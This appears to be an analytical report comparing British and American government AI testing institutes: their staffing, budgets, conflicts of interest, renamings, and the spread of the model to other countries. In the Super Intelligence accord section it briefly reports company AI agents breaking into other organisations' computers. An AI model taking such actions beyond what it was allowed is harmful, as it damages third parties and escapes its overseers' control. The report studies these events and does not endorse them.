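Hogarth told the Lords that private employers were offering the people he wanted to hire ten times what the government could pay. In the second progress report, which Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted, he called recruitment the hardest challenge the taskforce had faced. He wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

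The institute paid well by public-sector standards. By 2026, staff below the most senior level could earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, but many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to leave after a few years.

The taskforce's line to the prime minister probably helped as well. A researcher thinking of leaving a laboratory would want to know that someone with power would read the results. The line also gave officials elsewhere in government a reason to answer the taskforce's calls.

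Hogarth also tried to make sure that researchers who joined could keep doing research. The taskforce worked with the data science team in Downing Street to provide computing power and supported the building of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The companies had promised access to their models. Some recruits could also keep their existing jobs. Yarin Gal, for example, became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford.

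Another attraction was the advisory board. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, its best-known scientist; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. Hogarth thought these four had never served on a board together. Bengio couldn't direct the taskforce's work, but his presence suggested to other scientists that it was serious. He also chaired the international review of AI risks that governments agreed to at Bletchley, for which the institute's staff served as the secretariat.

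Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, noticed that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She compared it unfavourably with the inquiry into fertility treatment that the philosopher Mary Warnock had led in the 1980s, and said that Hogarth seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor on the board, asked for patience and said that more members would follow. The early board reflected his priorities, since security officials had three of the seven seats.

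Outside partners supplied expertise that the taskforce hadn't yet managed to hire. They included ARC Evals (the Alignment Research Center's testing team) and Trail of Bits (a cybersecurity company). The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to develop tests of AI's effects on society. The taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023). Several, including the Center for AI Safety, already belonged to the small network that had argued for testing. Using them saved time, but it also meant that the government's first advice on frontier risks came largely from people already worried about those risks.

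Hogarth published progress reports because, he said, good start-ups send their investors regular updates. The reports also served as job advertisements, naming new recruits and partners, praising individual civil servants and inviting readers to apply. They made the taskforce's promises public, so any failure to recruit would have been visible.

The published staff numbers need some care, because they don't all count the same people.

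| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the department | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September 2023 | 10 | Taskforce members with frontier AI expertise | Communications and Digital Committee |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| May 2026 | About 100 | All employees | The New York Times |

Hogarth's favourite measure was researchers' combined years of experience. In June 2023 the department's only researcher had three years of experience at the frontier. The taskforce claimed more than 50 years among its researchers by September and 150 by the end of October, when Hogarth announced that research capacity had tripled. Headcount had probably not tripled by then. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* says that 23 new researchers joined between October and early 2024. With the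 ten already there in September, that makes 33, close to the total the institute gave in May. A few senior or part-time people can add decades of experience without adding many working hours.

Two of these recruits became the institute's technical leaders. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and became a research director, then later chief scientist. They could decide which dangers the institute studied and how it tested for them, but they had no power over what companies did with the results. In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit where many researchers already lived.

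Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, said a weakness of this design was that a central group of specialists can bring expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it. The presence of GCHQ and national security officials partly addressed this problem, but it did less for departments such as health or education, which the original taskforce had hoped to help. Lawrence also wondered why security work of this kind wasn't in the Ministry of Defence.

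### What the budget figures measure

Published figures for the institute's budget range from tens to hundreds of millions of pounds. The £100 million announced in April 2023 was start-up money for the whole taskforce, including its plans for infrastructure and public services, and ministers set no period for spending it. In January 2025 TIME used the same figure for the institute and said it was about ten times the American institute's budget.

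The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had £360 million in government funding. This is probably a total for several years, since the institute's yearly funding was £66 million. The newspaper compared this with the roughly $10 million that the US centre would receive in 2026 alone, which makes the gap look much wider than the almost sixfold difference in yearly funding.

In October 2026, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government's budget would provide an additional £120 million for the institute. This money was on top of existing plans, so it isn't the institute's annual budget.

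Salaries account for only part of the spending. If all 100 or so employees earned £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of £66 million. Computing power, outside contracts and research grants presumably take up much of the rest. Baroness Harding had raised the issue in 2023, observing that £100 million buys quite a lot of researchers, and Hogarth asked in reply how many they should have.

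### Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth became chair, he owned shares in companies whose work the taskforce would examine. He and Munby reviewed all his investments and agreed what to do about each. They decided that four fell directly within the taskforce's scope: the AI developers Anthropic, Conjecture and Stability AI, and Lakera, which sells security tools for AI systems.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and gave up any personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that Munby had judged to be out of scope. Because the sales took time, he and Munby fixed the prices at their June 2023 levels so that he could not profit from a rise in the companies' value while in office. He agreed not to take part in purchasing decisions in which he had an interest or pass on confidential information. He stayed at his investment firm, Plural,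 but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

Hogarth called the choice to sell "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

The safeguards were fairly strict, but for more than a year the public could not verify most of them. When Hogarth took the job, the government promised "divestments" without naming the companies or setting a deadline. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked for more detail. Munby (2023) replied that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive.

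In the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee wrote that the government's seriousness had reassured it. It found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. But it wanted people in such posts to be required to confirm publicly, within six months, that they had dealt with their conflicts of interest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) in October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment.

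The committee also worried that officials who lack technical knowledge may come to rely on a small group of industry experts and absorb their assumptions, a kind of capture that selling shares cannot prevent. It called this risk "real and growing" and recommended that the department build regular outside challenge into its decisions. Computer Weekly reported that Stowell later criticised the government for doing too little about it.

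The question arose again in 2026, when Clifford, who had helped to set up the government's testing body, joined Anthropic, a company whose models that body tests. His job was to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. At first he planned to go on chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned from ARIA in September, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of acting improperly.

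### How the institute outlasted its sponsor

Sunak, the institute's political sponsor, lost the general election of July 2024, and de Zoete, one of his closest advisers on AI, left his post that month. But Hogarth, Ilott, Leung and Irving were all still in their jobs when TIME wrote about the institute in January 2025.

The incoming Labour government had several reasons to keep the institute. Labour had promised in its campaign to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models, and it would need people who understood those models. The institute already had staff, money and a place in a department, so ministers would have had to decide to close it. It also had links with the security services and couldn't regulate anyone, so few people in government or industry had a motive to campaign against it. These reasons don't prove why ministers kept it, but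 together they are at least as plausible as any personal attachment to Sunak's project.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name fitted much of what the institute already did, since Hogarth had put national security first from the beginning. It also made the institute easier to defend to politicians who associated "safety" with regulation or policing speech. The decision not to work on bias ended any remaining hope that the institute would run the continuous public tests for discrimination that Whittlestone and Clark had wanted.

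The promised law did not follow. The Conservatives held back from legislating, and the King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill, as the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed out to Donelan. A year later Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. That would have moved it towards a statutory footing, meaning that its existence and powers would be set out in law and ministers alone could not remove them.

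Two years on, in October 2026, WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the government was still "examining stronger legal protections". Later that month, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That arrangement may have been changing, since the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) appeared under the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Without a law, the institute could move, shrink or close whenever ministers reorganised their departments.

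Hogarth's own post shows how informal these arrangements were. He was the institute's best-known leader, but a minister's written answer to Parliament listed him as serving only ten days a year, in a term that ended on 9 December 2025 (Murray, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). The New York Times still described him as chair the following May, and the institute's staff page also lists him in that role, so ministers may have renewed his appointment after the answer.

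The institute relied on a small group of people who moved between advising the prime minister and running the tests. After Labour won the election, Leung became AI adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. Leung could therefore explain the institute's findings to Downing Street and bring the prime minister's questions back to its researchers. Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at GCHQ, was interim director by May 2026.

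Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and became the institute's third prime minister. On 23 September the government announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. Her departure from those jobs left Burnham without an AI adviser until he appointed a successor. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a separate body from the one Hogarth had led in 2023. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. De Zoete had returned to government, and by November he and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors.

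When Andy Burnham took office, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" subject for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). That changed in November, after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to him about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute published the letter the next day, at Burnham's request, and he appeared before a committee of senior MPs the same day.

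He told them that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* added that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The attack and the letter came so close together that it is hard to say how much each influenced him. But the institute had direct access to a third prime minister, and had kept that access without any legal right to it.

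## Why has the American institute been less stable?

The American institute has had as little legal protection as the British one but has fared much worse. In its first three years, it had three names and at least four heads, and it stopped publishing its findings.

### An institute without an act of Congress

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and directed NIST to write guidelines for testing. Two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would house a new AI Safety Institute. Because NIST was already part of her department, she could create the institute quickly, without a vote in Congress, and a later commerce secretary could change it just as quickly.

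Raimondo was the institute's political sponsor and chose its leaders. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had come from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre started with Open Philanthropy funding. He helped write the executive order and then worked on the administration's policy for AI and national security. Like Henry de Zoete in London, he had influence because he spoke for the head of government.

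In February 2024 Raimondo made Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director. Kelly had worked on the domestic parts of the executive order as an economic adviser in the White House. She knew how to get the administration to make decisions but was not an AI researcher. Paul Christiano took charge of the technical side in April as head of AI safety, with the job of designing tests for dangerous capabilities. In March VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they thought his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity.

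Kelly announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Both companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release, and agreed to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Before the end of the year, the two institutes published their first joint tests, which covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements were voluntary, so this access depended on the companies' continued goodwill.

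In October Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models, a deadline that fell three months into the next president's term. But the memorandum gave classified testing of hacking abilities to the National Security Agency and nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, so the institute had to share the most sensitive subjects with larger agencies from the start.

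### Why the bills of 2024 failed

The institute's supporters saw that a new president might withdraw Biden's order, so they tried to write the institute into law before that could happen. In April 2024 the Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done this. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill to create a similar centre at NIST under a different name, and the science committee approved it in September.

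The companies whose models the institute tested supported the legislation. In October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Congress to pass a law by the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter. Neither bill would have forced companies to submit models for testing, which helps explain the broad support.

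Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber before that Congress ended in January 2025. Time was short after the summer, and the Republican election platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. Ted Cruz, the most senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and a critic of Biden's approach to AI, was about to become its chairman. Republicans who liked the idea of a testing centre had little reason to rush through a law to protect Biden's institute in the weeks before Trump took office.

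Supporters of stronger testing also disagreed about who should do it. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced models, but their bill gave the job to the Department of Energy rather than to the centre at NIST. The centre still had no permanent legal standing in 2026.

### From safety to standards

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office. Kelly left the institute in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The new administration told the institute's staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Trump could have closed the institute then without asking Congress.

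Several companies asked the administration to keep the institute. In a submission to the White House in March, Anthropic urged the government to preserve it and build on its agreements with developers. OpenAI suggested making it a single "front door" through which companies could deal with the federal government, and combined this with a request for relief from state AI laws. Both companies had an interest in keeping a voluntary federal tester, because the alternative might have been compulsory rules from many states. It is less clear who inside the administration persuaded Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to keep the institute.

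On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre's new tasks included helping industry write voluntary standards, making testing agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other countries.

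Much of the technical work survived this change. Testers could keep measuring whether models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and describe this as national security work. The centre's stated purpose changed more. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 presented the United States as in a global race to set AI standards and secure military and economic advantages. Under the plan, the centre was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

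In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This gave Republicans their own reason to value the centre. While a Biden appointee could defend it as a check on dangerous technology, a Trump appointee could defend it as a way to show that American models were better and safer than Chinese ones. The British government had renamed its institute to emphasise security in February 2025, so both bodies survived a change of government partly by describing their work differently.

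### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports a milder account from a Commerce official, in which the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and "decided to move in a different direction" before he had finished the formalities of joining.

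Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Other parts of the government were moving closer to the company. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had given access to only about 40 organisations. In mid-April, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the model.

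The reported objection to appointing Burns was that he had worked for Anthropic, at a time when the administration was quarrelling with the company. There was also a reasonable concern about conflicts of interest, because someone who has recently left a company may go easy on its products or hope to return. The Commerce Department could have addressed this by keeping Burns out of any evaluation of Anthropic's models. Britain had dealt with a more serious conflict when Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares and accepted limits on the decisions he could take. Selling shares would not have resolved the objection to Burns's former employer.

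The removal also made the job harder to fill. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them, so applicants now had to consider whether the White House might fall out with their former employer. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a neuroscientist by training who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had no comparable link to Anthropic.

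### How other agencies took over after Mythos

Mythos looked like the kind of event the centre had been built for. An AI company had produced a model it considered too dangerous to release, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the resulting turn towards oversight as a "sea change" in Washington. In May the centre signed its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened, and the centre had already developed a method to use.

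But other officials had better access to the president and different proposals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles was receptive to him. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinated cybersecurity policy from the White House, also wanted a leading role and clashed with Bessent. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", had left that post in March, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave.

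Trump signed the resulting executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences for releasing models.

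The order doesn't mention the centre. It lists the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, among the people to consult. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed text with a draft from May and finds that the White House added even this role after the draft. The White House also shortened the access period, which the draft had set at a maximum of 90 days. Some in industry had wanted 14 days.

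A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the models it tested while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, the centre was still expected to test models and share the results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

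There was a reasonable case for secrecy, because a report that explains exactly how a model breaks into a bank's network could help a criminal do the same. This argument is much weaker for the general results of an evaluation, or for a comparison between Chinese and American models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for publishing in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He said that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, with the centre publishing whatever it safely could.

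Budd's letter is good evidence that the centre had supporters in the president's party. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* included a harsher criticism, that the administration was censoring a civilian agency meant to do public work.

### Fall's resignation and Gold Eagle

The centre still had some influence that summer. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's latest models in June, Fall handled talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks.

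On 14 July, under the June order, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The participants included the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, but NDTV described the centre as "notably absent". This matters less than the centre's omission from the order's testing provisions, because the centre's main job is to test AI, while Gold Eagle's is to repair software. Still, the centre might have been expected to take part, because it had spent two years studying how well models find such vulnerabilities.

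Fall resigned six days later, after about three months as director. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) but gave no reason, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that he left because other agencies had taken over the centre's work. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head while also serving as director of NIST.

In August the White House finished the testing framework that the June order required. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know its details. Members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

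### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. Trump rejected new regulation. On 29 September he met the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and they signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

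The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that these include each company's own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by its board of directors. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also agreed to stop their systems from hacking in "unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

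These commitments cover much of what the centre does. It tests models, and it was supposed to bring companies together to write voluntary standards. Under the accord, the companies test their own models, hire the auditors and hold the meetings on standards. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) what role would be left for government testing under such a system.

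Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said in October that the administration was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The centre would be an obvious choice for this work because it already has agreements with the main developers and access to models that an auditor might never see, but Kupor did not assign it the job. The centre also keeps some role in the framework for testing models before release, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how large that role is.

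Kupor spoke as vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which Trump had announced on 4 October. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including security standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether he would have authority over safety standards or the review of advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

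### From NIST towards the White House

Trump had also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out that researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI that doesn't yet exist and would far exceed humans at every kind of thinking. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The 2025 renaming had come with a new mission, but this one seems to have followed from Trump's order.

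The change in who supervised the centre mattered more. On 12 October The Information reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays two explanations from that story. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. Both officials had an interest in making their side look good, but if the Commerce official is right, the White House didn't simply seize the centre from an unwilling department.

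In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass a technology company or the president. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no written rule about who can see or change a draft. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, saw a wider move towards treating model safety as a national security matter that the executive branch handles in secret. He thought consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would get less attention as a result.

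The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, went further and warned of a "de facto AI model licensing system" under the president's control. The June order rules out a licensing requirement, but the export restrictions on Anthropic had already shown that the administration could keep a model off the market by other means. A testing body whose staff answer to the White House could supply technical reasons for such a decision, or find it hard to question one.

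Supporters of the closer tie to the White House expect it to raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget. The British experience gives them some support, since the taskforce's direct line to the prime minister helped it recruit researchers and get answers from the rest of government. NIST's director reports to the commerce secretary, who competes with other cabinet members for the president's attention, and the centre lost most of its arguments in 2026 while it was that far from the president. But the British institute kept publishing research while it was close to Downing Street, whereas the American centre moved closer to the White House after the White House had stopped its reports. The supporters' case will look stronger if the centre starts publishing again and gets a permanent director and more money, but none of this had happened by the time of the Associated Press report.

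Access that depends on particular officials can also end when they leave. Trump removed Cairncross in November, after a series of computer failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Removing him was one of Stephen Miller's first tasks after replacing Wiles as chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On 23 November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would run the cyber office until the Senate had considered Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies. Cairncross, one of the two men who were supposed to supervise the centre's officials, was gone within six weeks of the first report of the plan. Clayton, his temporary replacement, was already in charge of the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force.

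### What explains the instability?

The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, a fraction of the British institute's. This limits how many specialists the centre can employ and how many models it can test at once, and makes it easier for a larger agency to claim that it could do the work better. But the budget can't explain why the centre's position got so much worse in 2026, because Congress had provided about the same amount in 2024, when the institute was signing its first agreements and gaining responsibilities.

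The lack of a statute only partly explains the American institute's instability, since the British institute has survived without one. A law could have fixed the centre's name and duties and required regular public reports, which would have made the June halt much harder to order. It would probably not have saved Burns's job, because presidents have wide control over who runs federal agencies. Nor would it have stopped Trump from giving the NSA a larger role.

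Partisan conflict fits the events of 2025 well. The institute existed because of Biden's order, and the new administration disliked the word "safety" in its name. This explanation fits 2026 less well, because the officials who argued over the centre that year all served Trump, and its defenders included a Republican senator. Burns lost his post over a dispute between the administration and a company, and the June order came out of a contest among departments.

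The loss of sponsors and the centre's place inside NIST probably did more damage. Raimondo and Buchanan left office with Biden, and Kelly soon followed. The centre never found another sponsor whom the president listened to, while Bessent had an ally in the chief of staff. NIST suited the centre in 2025 because people in both parties could support work on "standards". But NIST is a civilian agency that does most of its work in public, which became a disadvantage once the White House decided that the most important tests should be secret. The Bletchley taskforce had avoided some of this trouble by putting the head of GCHQ on its advisory board, which gave the security services a stake in its success.

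These explanations overlap, and comparing two countries can't separate them. Britain and the United States differ in their systems of government and their relations with AI companies, as well as in their institutes. American intelligence agencies are also much larger than Britain's, so they might have taken over testing AI models' hacking abilities regardless of who ran the centre.

Congress may reconsider a statute in January 2027, when the Democrats take control. They have accused the administration of deferring too much to technology companies. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so its sponsors would need more Republicans like Budd.

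## How did the idea spread to other governments?

Other governments began copying the British and American institutes before either had published much. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, and by that autumn seven jurisdictions had similar bodies.

Political scientists who study how policies spread distinguish learning, where a government adopts a policy because it sees that the policy worked elsewhere, from imitation, where it adopts a policy because governments it respects have done so, whatever the results. For AI safety, it also mattered that experts visited other countries to make the case in person, and that international summits gave leaders a deadline for having something to announce. These routes are hard to tell apart from outside, partly because few ministers will admit to imitating other governments.

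### The first institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the "first wave" of institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, with bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. All three first-wave institutes were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate. Their central activity was testing, which supported research, the writing of standards, and cooperation between governments, companies and scientists.

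Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of power had helped them by keeping them small, expert and out of the political fights that regulation brings. Being part of government still gave them some influence over companies, which might face stricter rules if they refused access.

They also described three challenges. First, an institute that specialises in safety may neglect bias, and some critics thought it would harm innovation. Second, it may duplicate the work of standards bodies or the United Nations, through which China preferred to cooperate. Third, an institute gets its access through a close relationship with industry, which may affect its impartiality.

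The shared features partly result from how the study grouped its cases, since it put the three most similar institutes together. The study did not address why governments had adopted the model, but it contains useful evidence on that question. Only the British institute had published significant testing work by then. The Japanese institute had said it would not do its own research and development, and Singapore had given an existing research centre a new role in May 2024, the month of the second AI summit, in Seoul. These governments could not have learned much from results, so imitation and the summit calendar better explain their decisions.

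Learning became a more plausible explanation in April 2026, when the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Technology secretary Liz Kendall then said that many countries were "extremely interested" in the institute's lessons, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She was promoting her own department's institute, but by then it had results to show other countries.

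More governments have set up AI safety bodies since 2024. France has turned its planned evaluation centre into a national institute, INESIA, which coordinates existing agencies. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024, and The New York Times also counted Australia, China and India among the countries with similar bodies by May 2026.

### How Australia got its institute

The main outside campaigner in Australia was Good Ancestors, a small charity run by Greg Sadler, a former political adviser who had spent 15 years in the public service. In July 2023 it coordinated submissions to a government consultation on AI, and a campaign called Australians for AI Safety published a letter asking the industry minister, Ed Husic, to take catastrophic risks seriously.

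In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, which gave campaigners a promise they could press the government to keep. That August, experts organised by Australians for AI Safety (2024) complained that the country was not yet in a position to contribute to global safety work. In January 2025 Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic case to the Treasury, arguing that an institute would speed up the adoption of AI by addressing public fears and help Australia win a share of the market for testing AI systems. Before the budget in March, an open letter warned that failing to keep the promise set a "dangerous precedent", as InnovationAus reported in *‘Dangerous precedent’*. The campaign also published a scorecard of election candidates' positions.

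In April, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) claimed that Australia was the only signatory that had not met its commitments. This was probably an exaggeration, since Germany and Italy had also signed and neither was on Araujo and colleagues' list of countries with an institute. The declaration was also loosely worded, supporting efforts to create institutes or other relevant bodies. But the claim was embarrassing, and ministers later described the promise in much the same way.

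Good Ancestors says it plays an "outside game" of media work and alliances with groups such as churches and unions, and an "inside game" of meetings with politicians and their advisers. It says officials sometimes mentioned hearing similar ideas elsewhere, which it took as a sign that the two approaches were reinforcing each other. This is a fundraising account, and the charity says it can't make all its evidence public. It also reports that the British institute funded some of its research on AI risks. The institute was therefore supporting a group that wanted Australia to build a similar body, although nothing suggests that the money paid for lobbying.

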